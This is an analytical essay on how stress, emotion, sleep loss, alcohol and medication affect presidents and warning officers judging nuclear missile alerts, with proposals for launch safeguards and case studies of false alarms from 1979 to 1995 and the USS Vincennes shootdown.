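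The closest measurement here comes from an experiment on a related problem, in which a terrible option looks acceptable beside a worse one. Participants considered a fictional war against Iran that the United States was expected to win on the ground. More of them were willing to use a nuclear weapon when a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians was offered alongside one that would kill two million. Adding the less deadly strike changed the preference of 37.4% of participants. Highly punitive people who said they had compared the two death tolls were 25 times as likely to choose the smaller strike as people without those traits.

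These people were not completely numb to civilian deaths, since they cared which bomb killed fewer. The rise in support does not prove that the comparison misled them, because someone could reject killing two million people and still accept killing 100,000. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to test whether people choose the smaller strike more often when it is offered beside the larger one than when it is the only nuclear option.

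Numbing might also make the enemy's civilians seem like a statistic to a president, but it could do the same to the Americans whom a real attack would kill.

### The most defensible goal

The prominence effect could explain why a president might treat those two groups differently. People who have to justify a choice tend to favour the option that best serves the goal they find easiest to defend, even if they also care a great deal about another goal. McDermott argues that this goal is usually security. A president might sincerely value the lives of foreign civilians and still give them almost no weight when deciding how to protect the country.

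A president might say in a calm discussion that he would accept the loss of some missile silos to avoid killing a million people by mistake. During an alert, he might find it much easier to defend protecting his own forces than accepting a loss to spare the other side. His values would be the same, but the need to justify himself would have changed how they influenced his choice.

McDermott cites earlier psychological research for the effect but gives no measurements from nuclear decisions. The effect would not necessarily favour launching. Launching on a false warning would invite a real nuclear attack, so a president concerned only with security would have a strong reason to wait. Much would depend on which option the advisers described as the safe one.

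### Fear of what, and anger at whom?

Since a president has no safe option, "fear makes people cautious" does not predict what a leader would do. Suppose a leader considers a mistaken launch *k* times as bad as leaving a real attack unanswered. Launching then makes sense only if the chance that the attack is real exceeds

*k* / (*k* + 1).

The values in the table are illustrative. The calm leader accepts the 91% chance from the earlier example of a single alarm in a grave crisis.

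| Leader | *k* | Chance needed to launch | Chance the leader believes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 19 | 95% | 91% | Wait |
| Afraid of losing the missiles | 4 | 80% | 91% | Launch |
| Afraid of starting a war by mistake | 99 | 99% | 91% | Wait |
| Angry and therefore more certain | 19 | 95% | 97% | Launch |

The two frightened leaders believe the same evidence but reach opposite decisions. The angry leader values the outcomes the same way the calm one does, but feels more certain that the attack is real.

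Fear is more likely to bias judgment in one direction for a warning officer, who decides only whether the attack is real. If fear raises estimates of danger, as it did among Americans after September 11, it would make the officer more likely to confirm a false alarm. But those Americans were estimating danger over the following year, whereas the officer has fresh sensor data to check.

Anger also requires someone to blame. In Schnakenberg and Wayne's formal model, in *Anger and Political Conflict Dynamics*, people become angry when an outcome is worse than they expected and someone else's actions caused it. While an alarm might still be a fault, a president has nobody in particular to be angry with. An AI system that named the attacker and described the launch as deliberate would give the president someone to blame, possibly before any person had checked the finding. The president's anger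 could then reinforce the system's stated certainty and make waiting for the radars seem pointless. This is an inference, because nobody has tested whether a machine's verdict can provoke anger in this way.

### Could horror hold leaders back?

Some emotion can help a president decide whether to use nuclear weapons. McDermott describes people's images of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as an emotional safeguard against using them, and fears that this safeguard is weakening as the last people who remember the bombings die. Post and colleagues want advisers to describe the consequences of each option as vividly as possible, to counteract numbing. On this view, a leader who felt no horror would be missing something important about the decision.

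Ferrer and Ellis found larger effects for integral emotions, which are about the decision itself. This gives the view some indirect support, since horror at what a launch would do is an integral emotion. But neither McDermott nor Post and colleagues show that vivid memories of Hiroshima have stopped a leader from launching. Picturing burned children in a foreign city might make a president hesitate, but the same image set in an American city might make the president want revenge. In an alert, the American city would probably come to mind first, because the briefing would begin with the missiles heading towards it.

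## What if the leader is exhausted, ill, medicated or drunk?

Most volunteers in experiments on stress, deadlines and emotion were healthy, sober and fully awake. But a missile warning could reach a president at three in the morning, after a week of short nights, or the day after surgery. Warning officers work in shifts, so they should be awake, but they may be tired.

### Too little sleep

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges) combined 70 articles about people who had stayed awake for 24 to 48 hours. The table's last column is again based on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve.

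| Ability | Effect of a night or two without sleep | Rested people outperformed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attention (lapses) | −0.76 | 22 |
| Working memory (accuracy) | −0.56 | 29 |
| Complex attention (accuracy) | −0.48 | 32 |
| Recalling information | −0.38 | 35 |
| Reasoning (accuracy) | −0.13, could be chance | 45 |

The loss of working memory from lack of sleep is nearly three times the average loss that Shields and colleagues found under acute stress. But sleepless people do worst at dull tasks such as waiting for a signal, which resemble an officer's night shift more than a president's decision. A loud alarm can make up for a tired officer's wandering attention, but it cannot help the officer combine several reports.

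The small effect on reasoning is only mildly reassuring, because Lim and Dinges left out tests of decision-making, which differed too much to combine. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) reviewed 25 more recent studies of such tests. Sixteen found that lost sleep made decisions worse, and six found no significant effect.

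Researchers disagree most about how sleep loss affects risk-taking. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours. The students made riskier bets in a dice game and became worse at learning from their losses, though not from their wins. But in *Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making*, people took fewer risks to win money after 29.5 hours awake. Neither result transfers easily to a president's single decision.

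A single short night does less harm. *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function* (2024) combined 44 studies of people allowed two to six hours in bed. It found that their attention lapsed more often (effect size 0.49), but found no significant decline in working memory or self-control.

Several short nights are more dangerous, partly because people stop noticing the effect. In one laboratory experiment, healthy adults spent 14 nights with four, six or eight hours in bed. The two groups with less sleep got steadily worse at every task, yet after the first few days they felt hardly any sleepier. soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* points out that only the four-hour group got as bad as people who had gone two nights without sleep, while the six-hour group reached the level of one sleepless night. News reports often wrongly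 claim that six-hour nights did as much harm as two sleepless nights.

A long crisis could easily produce nights like these before any warning arrived. Soon after the Cuban missile crisis, Theodore Sorensen, an adviser to President Kennedy, wrote that he had seen "how brutally physical and mental fatigue can numb the good sense" of articulate men. George calls the remark cryptic because Sorensen did not say whom he meant or what they got wrong. It is still early, first-hand testimony that exhaustion affected people in the discussions about nuclear war.

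### The first minutes after waking

Sleep inertia is the grogginess and poor performance that follow waking, even after a good night's sleep. *Morning Sleep Inertia in Alertness and Performance* cites a brain-imaging study that suggests a cause. Areas that support basic consciousness became active almost at once, while frontal areas used for complex thought took up to 15 minutes to recover. A president could therefore sound awake on the phone before being able to think clearly.

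The most relevant experiment used a fire alarm to wake 12 people twice in one night, once from deep sleep and once from REM sleep. After each waking, they played ten three-minute rounds of a computer game about directing firefighters. According to *Effects of sleep inertia on decision making performance*, in the first three minutes they performed at 51% of their best level after deep sleep and 65% after REM sleep. *The effects of sleep inertia on decision-making performance* reports that they could still be as much as 20% below their best half an hour later.

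Those percentages are imprecise because they come from only twelve people, but a military exercise had a similar result. Researchers woke young reserve officers at 3 a.m., after less than three hours' sleep, and gave them 15 minutes to plan a response to an enemy attack. They planned markedly worse than officers who had slept until 7.30 and started an hour later. The officers woken at 3 a.m. had also slept less and worked at the worst time of night, so sleep inertia was probably only part of the cause.

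Being woken at night does not impair every kind of judgement. For *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* (2022), Frech, Häusser and colleagues telephoned 104 students and university staff, half of them between 2.30 and 4 a.m. and half in the afternoon, to test anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears. The people woken at night felt sleepier and said they made less effort, but they stayed no closer to the first number than the others. A groggy president may therefore be no more likely than an alert one to stay too close to the first probability an adviser or machine gives.

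Estimates of how long sleep inertia lasts vary widely. EASA's *Duration of sleep inertia*, a review of 70 studies for Europe's aviation regulator, gives a range of 0 to 35 minutes, while *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* mentions effects lasting up to two hours. Sleep inertia tends to be worse when people wake from deep sleep, wake between about 3 and 5 a.m., or have already lost sleep.

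The Sleep Research Society's *Fighting grogginess after sleep* (2023) advises people to wait at least 20 minutes after waking before making an important decision. Published estimates of a president's decision time run from two to twelve minutes, so a president woken by the warning would have to decide before the 20 minutes were up. A president who sleeps seven hours a night is asleep 29% of the time, and an enemy planning a surprise attack could time it for those hours.

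Caffeine and bright light are among the more promising remedies in EASA's review, but caffeine acts too slowly to help within a few minutes. Fear might wake a president faster than a laboratory alarm wakes a volunteer. Participants in the fire-alarm study knew there was no fire, so the researchers called for more work on that question.

### Alcohol and medicines

Lost sleep can impair people about as much as alcohol does. In 1997 the Australian researchers Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid tested people on a hand-eye coordination task. After 17 hours awake, people did about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for drivers in much of Europe. After 24 hours, they did about as badly as at 0.10%, which is over the limit in every US state. A president who got up at six and took a call at eleven at night would have been awake for 17 hours.

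The comparison covers coordination but not judgement. Alcohol also seems to make people focus on what is most obvious and neglect the context, an effect psychologists call alcohol myopia. If so, drinking would worsen the narrowing of attention that stress can cause.

A leader who has been drinking in the evening may be woken by an alert that night. Tokley tested this combination of alcohol and sleep inertia in a thesis on escaping from house fires. For the first ten minutes after waking, people who had drunk a moderate amount did no worse than people who were sober, apparently because sleep inertia already impaired both groups so much. Between 10 and 20 minutes, the combination became worse than either alone on a task that required divided attention. For a president with six minutes to decide, being asleep beforehand might matter more than a few glasses of wine, but Tokley's result does not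 cover heavy drinking.

Medicines vary more, because their effects depend on the dose, the timing and how used to them the person is.

| Type of medicine | Likely effect in an alert |
|---|---|
| Sleeping pills and other sedatives | Slow reactions and poor memory, especially if the call comes a few hours after the dose |
| Stimulants such as amphetamine | More alertness in tired people, but not necessarily better judgement, and possible overconfidence at high doses |
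| Opioid painkillers | Drowsiness and slower thinking, mainly when someone starts taking them or raises the dose |

US Army researchers tested stimulants on people who had gone two nights without sleep. The drugs restored alertness, but the participants still chose badly in a gambling task. A stimulant could therefore hide a leader's exhaustion from advisers without curing it. Refusing treatment for severe pain also has a drawback, because the pain is distracting.

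### What the records show about leaders

Arguments for changing the launch system often list impaired presidents. Collina, of the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that supports arms control, names Kennedy's painkillers, Nixon's drinking, Reagan's dementia and Trump's coronavirus infection. The evidence is stronger for some of these cases than for others. Knight-Boyle notes that doctors diagnosed Reagan's Alzheimer's disease five years after he left office, which leaves open whether it affected him as president. Even good evidence that a president was ill doesn't show that the illness changed a decision.

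The British prime minister Anthony Eden had suffered from attacks of fever since surgeons damaged his bile duct in 1953. During the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt, he was also taking Drinamyl, a mixture of a stimulant and a sedative. George describes him as close to physical and emotional collapse, but that was after the invasion had failed, so it cannot explain his decision to invade. The drug might have affected his judgement earlier, but his cabinet and the French and Israeli governments also supported the invasion.

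Kennedy's medical records show that he took many drugs, including steroids for a hormone disorder and strong painkillers for his back. He secretly recorded his meetings during the Cuban missile crisis, which makes it unusually easy to check how well he was thinking. On the tapes he follows complicated arguments and resists pressure for an immediate air strike. The tapes are good evidence that a heavily medicated president can still think clearly, but they don't show that every heavily medicated president would.

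The strongest evidence about Nixon's drinking is a telephone transcript from 11 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The British prime minister wanted to speak to Nixon, and Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told his deputy that the president had been "loaded" when Kissinger last talked to him. On the night of 24 October, after the Soviet leader threatened to send troops to the region, Kissinger and other senior officials met without Nixon, who was upstairs and reportedly asleep, and put US forces around the world on higher alert.

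Nobody made a comparable record of Nixon's condition that second night. He wrote in his memoirs that he had approved of a military alert beforehand. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Background Overview of 25th Amendment Legislation* (2020) describes him as physically and psychologically impaired, but it is a political document written 47 years later, and it misdates the event to 1974. It is well established that his advisers raised the alert in a meeting he did not attend. They had several hours, and changing the alert level did not require the president's codes.

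Brewminate (2026), a history website, repeats another story, from the last weeks of Nixon's presidency, that defence secretary James Schlesinger told the military to check with him or Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order from Nixon. The story rests on later accounts, not on a written order. Schlesinger had no clear legal power to stop a nuclear order from the president, so if he did give that instruction, officers in a real alert would have had to choose which of the two men to obey.

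Boris Yeltsin's drinking was partly public, since television cameras filmed him unsteadily conducting a band in Berlin in 1994. His heart disease is better documented. Before surgery in November 1996, he signed a decree handing his powers, including control of nuclear weapons, to his prime minister, and he took them back within a day. The handover worked because he knew when he would be unconscious, but no such arrangement covered the evenings when he drank.

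| Leader | Evidence of the condition | Evidence that it changed a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Eden, 1956 | Strong: medical records | Weak: others backed the same plan |
| Kennedy, 1962 | Strong: medical records | Weak: the tapes suggest clear thinking |
| Nixon, 11 October 1973 | Strong: a transcript from the time | Slight: he missed a telephone call |
| Nixon, 24 October 1973 | Disputed: mostly later accounts | Moderate: advisers acted without him |
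| Yeltsin, 1990s | Strong for heart disease, good for drinking | None public about a nuclear decision |

An injured president can also lose the means of giving an order. After a gunman shot Reagan in 1981, hospital staff cut off his clothes and threw them away with his authentication card. Knight-Boyle reports that the FBI found the card in a hospital rubbish bin.

### Screening everyone except the president

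The US Personnel Reliability Program screens the people who guard, maintain and launch nuclear weapons. Officials interview them and check their background and medical history before they start work. Supervisors and medical staff then watch for heavy drinking, drug use, emotional trouble and medicines that affect alertness, and a commander can suspend someone the same day. In the late 1970s the programme covered about 120,000 people and removed about 5,000 a year, or roughly 4%.

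Presidents face no equivalent test. They choose their own doctors and decide what to publish about their health. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

If the 4% rate applied to presidents, a president would have about an 85% chance (0.96⁴) of staying certified for a four-year term. This is only an illustration, since presidents are much older than the average missile crew member and are selected very differently. A president would also have to decide alone, whereas launch crews work in pairs.

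Rules and regular checks miss some impairment, even among people who know they are being watched. In 2013 the Air Force punished launch officers who had left a blast door open while a crewmate slept during a 24-hour shift. Crew members may take turns to sleep, but only with the door shut. The same year the Air Force dismissed the general in charge of all its land-based nuclear missiles after he drank heavily on an official visit to Moscow. In 2016 it investigated guards at a missile base in Wyoming for drug use, and courts martial later convicted several of them of using LSD. None of these people was assessing a missile warning.

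### Can anyone remove an impaired president in time?

The Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets presidents hand their powers temporarily to the vice president, as Reagan and George W. Bush did for a few hours during medical procedures. If a president is unable or unwilling to do so, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to serve. A president who disputes the declaration regains those powers unless two-thirds of each house of Congress votes against him. Gustafson (2009) writes in *Presidential Inability and Subjective Meaning* that nobody has authoritatively defined inability.

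Congress has up to three weeks to settle such a dispute. The first step is quicker, but the vice president would still need the signatures of at least eight cabinet members, which nobody could collect during a ten-minute alert. The amendment suits a planned operation or a long illness, but it does little about a president who is drunk for one night.

Several reformers therefore want to find problems earlier. *Can the Twenty-fifth Amendment Deal with a Disabled President?* proposes a medical committee that would report on the president's health every year and meet urgently if doubts arose. The Bulwark's *Want to Be President?* would make candidates meet the mental health standards for airline pilots. A bill published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) would let Congress send a commission to examine the president and lists alcohol and drug use among the grounds for finding a president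 unable to serve.

In *A Presidential Disability Commission Under the 25th Amendment*, the law professor Brian Kalt warns that such a commission could give presidents more reason to hide an impairment. Missile crews also have reason to hide impairments, because they can lose their jobs for reporting them. A president would find it easier to hide one, since the White House doctor works for the president. A yearly examination might well detect dementia, but it would miss a sleeping pill taken an hour before an alert.

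Requiring a second person's consent would add a check at the moment of decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2020) proposes that the Pentagon send a launch order only if two other senior officials confirm it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person would approve a launch on a false alarm 10% of the time and a justified launch 90% of the time, independently of the others.

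| People who must agree | Launch on a false alarm | Launch when justified |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 90% |
| Two | 1% | 81% |
| Three | 0.1% | 73% |

The table will appeal to readers who care mainly about avoiding a mistaken war, but its last column will worry those more concerned with deterrence. The gain in the middle column also depends on the officials making independent judgments. Three officials woken at 3 a.m. and given the same briefing could all make the same mistake. An official who was already awake and on duty would be a better check on a groggy president than a more senior one who had also been asleep.

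Knight-Boyle also objects that the second official might be dead or out of reach, and that a disagreement could leave the country unable to respond. She adds that a defence secretary owes the job to the president, so might not resist. If the secretary did resist, an unelected official would be overruling an elected one, which may be unconstitutional. But she cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, so the present system has a legitimacy problem too.

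Some proposals avoid the objection about speed by exempting responses to an attack. A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose that the defence secretary and attorney general certify a launch order, except "under conditions of enemy attack". A convincing false alarm would look like an enemy attack, so neither safeguard would be certain to apply when a president was about to launch by mistake.

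*Protecting Against an Unable President* (Cholden-Brown, De Wolff and colleagues, 2020) recommends the more modest step of setting procedures for notifying top security officials whenever a president is considering nuclear use. This would give nobody a veto, but it would increase the chance that someone on the call could hear slurred speech and urge the president to wait. It would depend on those officials joining in time, which Blair says they often failed to do in exercises.

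More time would help with almost any temporary impairment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* notes that a president can already choose to absorb an attack and respond with the surviving forces, with catastrophic consequences if the attack is real. Winnefeld's "decide under attack" option would delay the order's effect by a few hours, which would give a president time to wake up fully. A president who had drunk heavily would need longer, and would first have to be clear-headed enough to choose the delay.

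## What did people do in real alerts with minutes to decide?

As far as the public knows, no American president has ever joined a conference call about incoming nuclear missiles, so the records of real alerts are mostly about officers and advisers. The best documented are the nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995. In a fifth case, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had minutes to identify an approaching aircraft, and shot down what turned out to be an airliner.

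### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, US warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD's display included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, which could have landed well within half an hour.

Defence secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo enclosed with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). He wrote that officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, noticed anomalies within sixty seconds. Both centres received some sensor data directly, and the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected nothing. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, a threat assessment conference concluded that there was no attack, and nobody called the next conference, which would have included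 the president.

Other records are less reassuring. According to the National Security Archive's summary, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Harold Brown also told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews did and that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, but he was also defending the system. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, complained in a note that "it is not possible to figure out what happened".

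The cause is not fully clear either. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers and somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that reportedly nobody had told the president or the defence secretary about the alarm. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called this the start of a propaganda campaign. But Carter himself wrote on Harold Brown's memo, "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately" (State Department, *National Security Policy*).

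Five weeks earlier, a Pentagon duty officer had faced a smaller alarm based on less evidence. Odom listened to the conference call at 4 a.m. and described it the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). One of three west coast radars indicated, with high confidence, that a submarine-launched missile would land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom thought the rules required the duty officer to bring in Brzezinski, Harold Brown and the country's most senior general. The officer considered doing so but decided against it because no other radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected a spent rocket falling out of orbit.

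Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He said he could have connected Brzezinski and the president at once, but they would have had only uncertain data. His restraint is easier to understand with one missile heading for the sea than it would be with hundreds heading for cities.

### The faulty chip, June 1980

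The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted much longer, although the officers had doubts about it from the start. The table combines the times in another memo from Harold Brown to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), with those in a military talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980).

| Minutes after the first display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows two submarine missiles, then quickly 200 |
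| 2 | It orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | Its screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 24 | He raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 28 | NORAD formally reports no attack |
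| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. The same boards also displayed the sensor readings, which showed no missiles, and Harold Brown told Carter that the duty officers therefore knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. NORAD's own screen never showed the missiles. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD's staff could not see what their computer was sending to everyone else, so a call from Strategic Air Command could establish only that the two centres' screens differed.

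The bomber crews moved so early because the duty officer had instructions to alert them on any indication of attack. Hart and Goldwater considered this prudent because bombers need time to escape and their engines can be shut down again. Their explanation of what the Pentagon's duty officer did is less convincing. They say he called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. If everyone already disbelieved the data, it is hard to see why he waited ten minutes and then chose a step that sent a command plane into the air.

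Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles reappeared. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed 2,000 missiles, while those at the Pentagon showed 6 and those at the reserve command post showed 2,020. Strategic Air Command again told its crews to start engines within two minutes. The Pentagon's conference ended about four minutes after the first display, but the bomber alert lasted 17 minutes. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers kept this alarm from reaching the level of a threat assessment conference.

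Strategic Air Command then began requiring the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. Investigators traced the fault to a single chip, although Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

### How close did Brzezinski come to waking Carter?

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA. According to Gates, Brzezinski said that Odom woke him at three in the morning to report that the Soviets had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He told Odom to confirm the launch and the targets, and to check that the bombers were taking off.

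Odom called back and reported 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski believed that the United States had to strike back. He did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. One minute before he planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

Gates blamed the false alert on exercise tapes, which points to November 1979 as the date of the call, and the National Security Archive used that date in 2012. Kimball's *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) changed the date to 3 June 1980 after more documents were released. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* also gives the June date.

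The June alarm fits the story better than the November one, because it began at about 2.26 a.m. in Washington, while the November alarm came in mid-morning. The June screens showed 200 missiles and then 2,020, which together come close to the 2,200 that Brzezinski remembered. Odom said he had monitored the conference call that night and found it "eerie". Some of the story must still be muddled, because Kimball attributes the June call to the simulation software that caused the November alarm.

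If the call did come in June, Brzezinski was closer to believing in the attack than the officers, who had concluded within minutes that the data were false. He was alone at home, and in Gates's account he twice heard how many missiles had been reported before he heard that the sensors had detected none. This is the clearest sign in the records that doubts can get lost on the way from the crews to the leader.

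However, the evidence is one man's memory, retold by another man in 1996. Brzezinski (1980), in *Missile Warning Incident*, answered Carter's technical questions soon after the alarm without mentioning a night-time call. The omission proves little, since he may already have told Carter in person. The decision would have been Carter's, and no one can know what he would have done. He might first have asked what the radars showed.

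In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged forces and plans that would let a president ride out an attack and respond later, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

### Petrov and the five missiles, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the shift at the satellite control centre south of Moscow, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. A land-based missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but his superiors and the Soviet leadership needed most of that time. Petrov told the Washington Post in 1999 that he decided after about five minutes.

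Petrov looked for confirmation, but colleagues watching the satellite's visible-light images saw no rocket plumes. Ground radars also detected nothing, although it was too early for them to detect a missile from America. He also thought the system was unfinished and that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm, though he privately thought there was about a 50% chance that the attack was real. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

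The political situation was tense and gave him no reassurance. Earlier that year President Reagan had announced a plan for missile defences in space, which greatly alarmed the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before the alarm. Someone judging only by the base rate might have found this alarm more believable than the American one of 1979.

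People still disagree about how much depended on Petrov. Kimball writes that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow, but in Petrov's account he called his superiors and told them it was false. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations objected that no single officer could have started or prevented a war, because a launch order required confirmation from several systems. The rules may have required that, but a report of a real attack would have put frightened leaders under pressure while the radars still showed nothing. Nearly everything known about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave many years later.

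### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators correctly detected a rocket climbing from the direction of the Norwegian Sea. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but its size and early path resembled those of a missile from an American submarine. A single such missile could have been meant to disable Russian radars before a larger attack. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews.

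A missile fired from a submarine in those waters could have hit Russia in roughly ten minutes. The officers sent the warning up the chain of command and kept tracking the object. Within minutes they could see that it was heading away from Russia. It came down near the Arctic islands of Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch.

This is the only nuclear alarm described here that apparently reached a national leader before it was resolved. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and he is said to have conferred with his defence minister and chief of staff. Using the briefcase opened a communications link, but that doesn't show he considered a launch, and no public record shows that anyone recommended one. Some Russian specialists doubt that the danger was ever serious. Yeltsin was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to appear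 in command. Without the records of those calls, nobody can say whether he had a decision to make or how close he came to making it.

### The USS Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the Vincennes was firing at Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with civilian airlines. The aircraft was Iran Air 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai that was running about half an hour late. Seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

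Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His crew looked for other evidence. They sent repeated warnings on distress frequencies and got no answer. One man searched a list of airline flights but missed the right one, and an officer told Rogers that the plane might be commercial. No civilian leader took part in the decision, but Rogers reported his intentions to the regional task force commander, who agreed that he could fire after a warning.

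The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its data, so the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare what the system displayed with what the crew reported. Such a comparison is impossible for the nuclear alarms.

| | What the system recorded | What some of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily, to about 12,000 feet | Descending towards the ship, at under 8,000 feet |
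| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots and rising |
| Identification code | A code that civilian and military aircraft both use | Also a military code linked to F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside the commercial air corridor | Away from the centre line, and so suspicious |

Fogarty found that the consoles showed the aircraft's height, speed and code correctly, but the system did not classify it as an airliner. People assigned identities to contacts, and this code was not enough to identify the aircraft. The large screens did not show whether a contact was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare one altitude reading with the next. These findings support only part of what Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?*, that the system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress.

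The crew therefore had no judgment from the system to reject. Some of them misread or misreported correct data, and others acted on what they heard. The false military code had also come through a machine, a code-reading device that an operator had apparently left trained on the airfield, where it could have picked up a military plane on the ground. The case is a poor example of people overruling a correct machine, though Kahn and colleagues are right that better use of the system might have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

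Fogarty attributed the distorted reports to stress and expectation. After the false code, key members of the crew believed they were tracking an F-14 and unconsciously fitted later information to that belief. They had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, the ship was already in a battle, and a year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark, whose crew had not defended the ship in time. In terms of the recognition-primed decision model, the crew recognized the wrong situation and then failed to notice that events no longer matched it.

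Roberts and Dotterway offered a different explanation in *The Vincennes Incident* (1995). The ships' combined computer systems had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number went to a distant American aircraft that was descending. A crewman who looked up the old number could have read the screen correctly and still reported a descent. If so, the fault lay partly in the system's design.

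Iran maintains that the attack was deliberate. American officials first said the ship was in international waters, but in 1992 Admiral William Crowe, the former top US military officer, acknowledged that it had been inside Iranian waters. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. Unlike the captain who ordered the attack, he was not under fire from gunboats, which suggests that combat affected the decision but does not prove it.

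### What the cases share

| Alert | Machine output | Time taken to judge it | Evidence people sought | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | 1,400 missiles | Under 6 minutes, or more than 8 | Direct sensor data | Senior officers |
| June 1980 | Changing numbers, up to 2,020 | Minutes, but 33 to end the alert | Direct sensor data, other command posts | Probably Brzezinski |
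| September 1983 | 5 missiles | About 5 minutes | Visible-light images, sense of the attack | Petrov's superiors |
| January 1995 | 1 real rocket | Minutes | The rocket's path | Yeltsin, by his own account |
| July 1988 | 1 real aircraft | Under 4 minutes | Radio calls, flight list | Task force commander |

In the nuclear alarms, people looked for a source independent of the one raising the alarm, and some also asked whether the reported attack made sense. The first check did more to show that the alarms were false. Petrov reasonably doubted that a real attack would involve only five missiles, but the same test would have made the simulated attack of 1979 look real, because it was a large one.

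The crew of the Vincennes also looked for confirmation, but they had to judge what an aircraft was and what it intended, as the Russian officers did with a rocket in 1995. More radars would only have confirmed that the aircraft was there. In 1979, 1980 and 1983 there were no missiles, so a second sensor that detected nothing was strong evidence of a fault. The Russians could watch until the rocket turned out to be heading elsewhere, but the airliner was flying roughly towards the Vincennes, so each minute of waiting seemed to make the ship less safe.

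Officers in the American alarms could also take harmless steps while they waited, such as starting bomber engines or calling a conference. Rogers had already issued his warnings, and his remaining choice was whether to fire. A president near the end of a decision window would be in a position more like Rogers's than that of the officers in Colorado.

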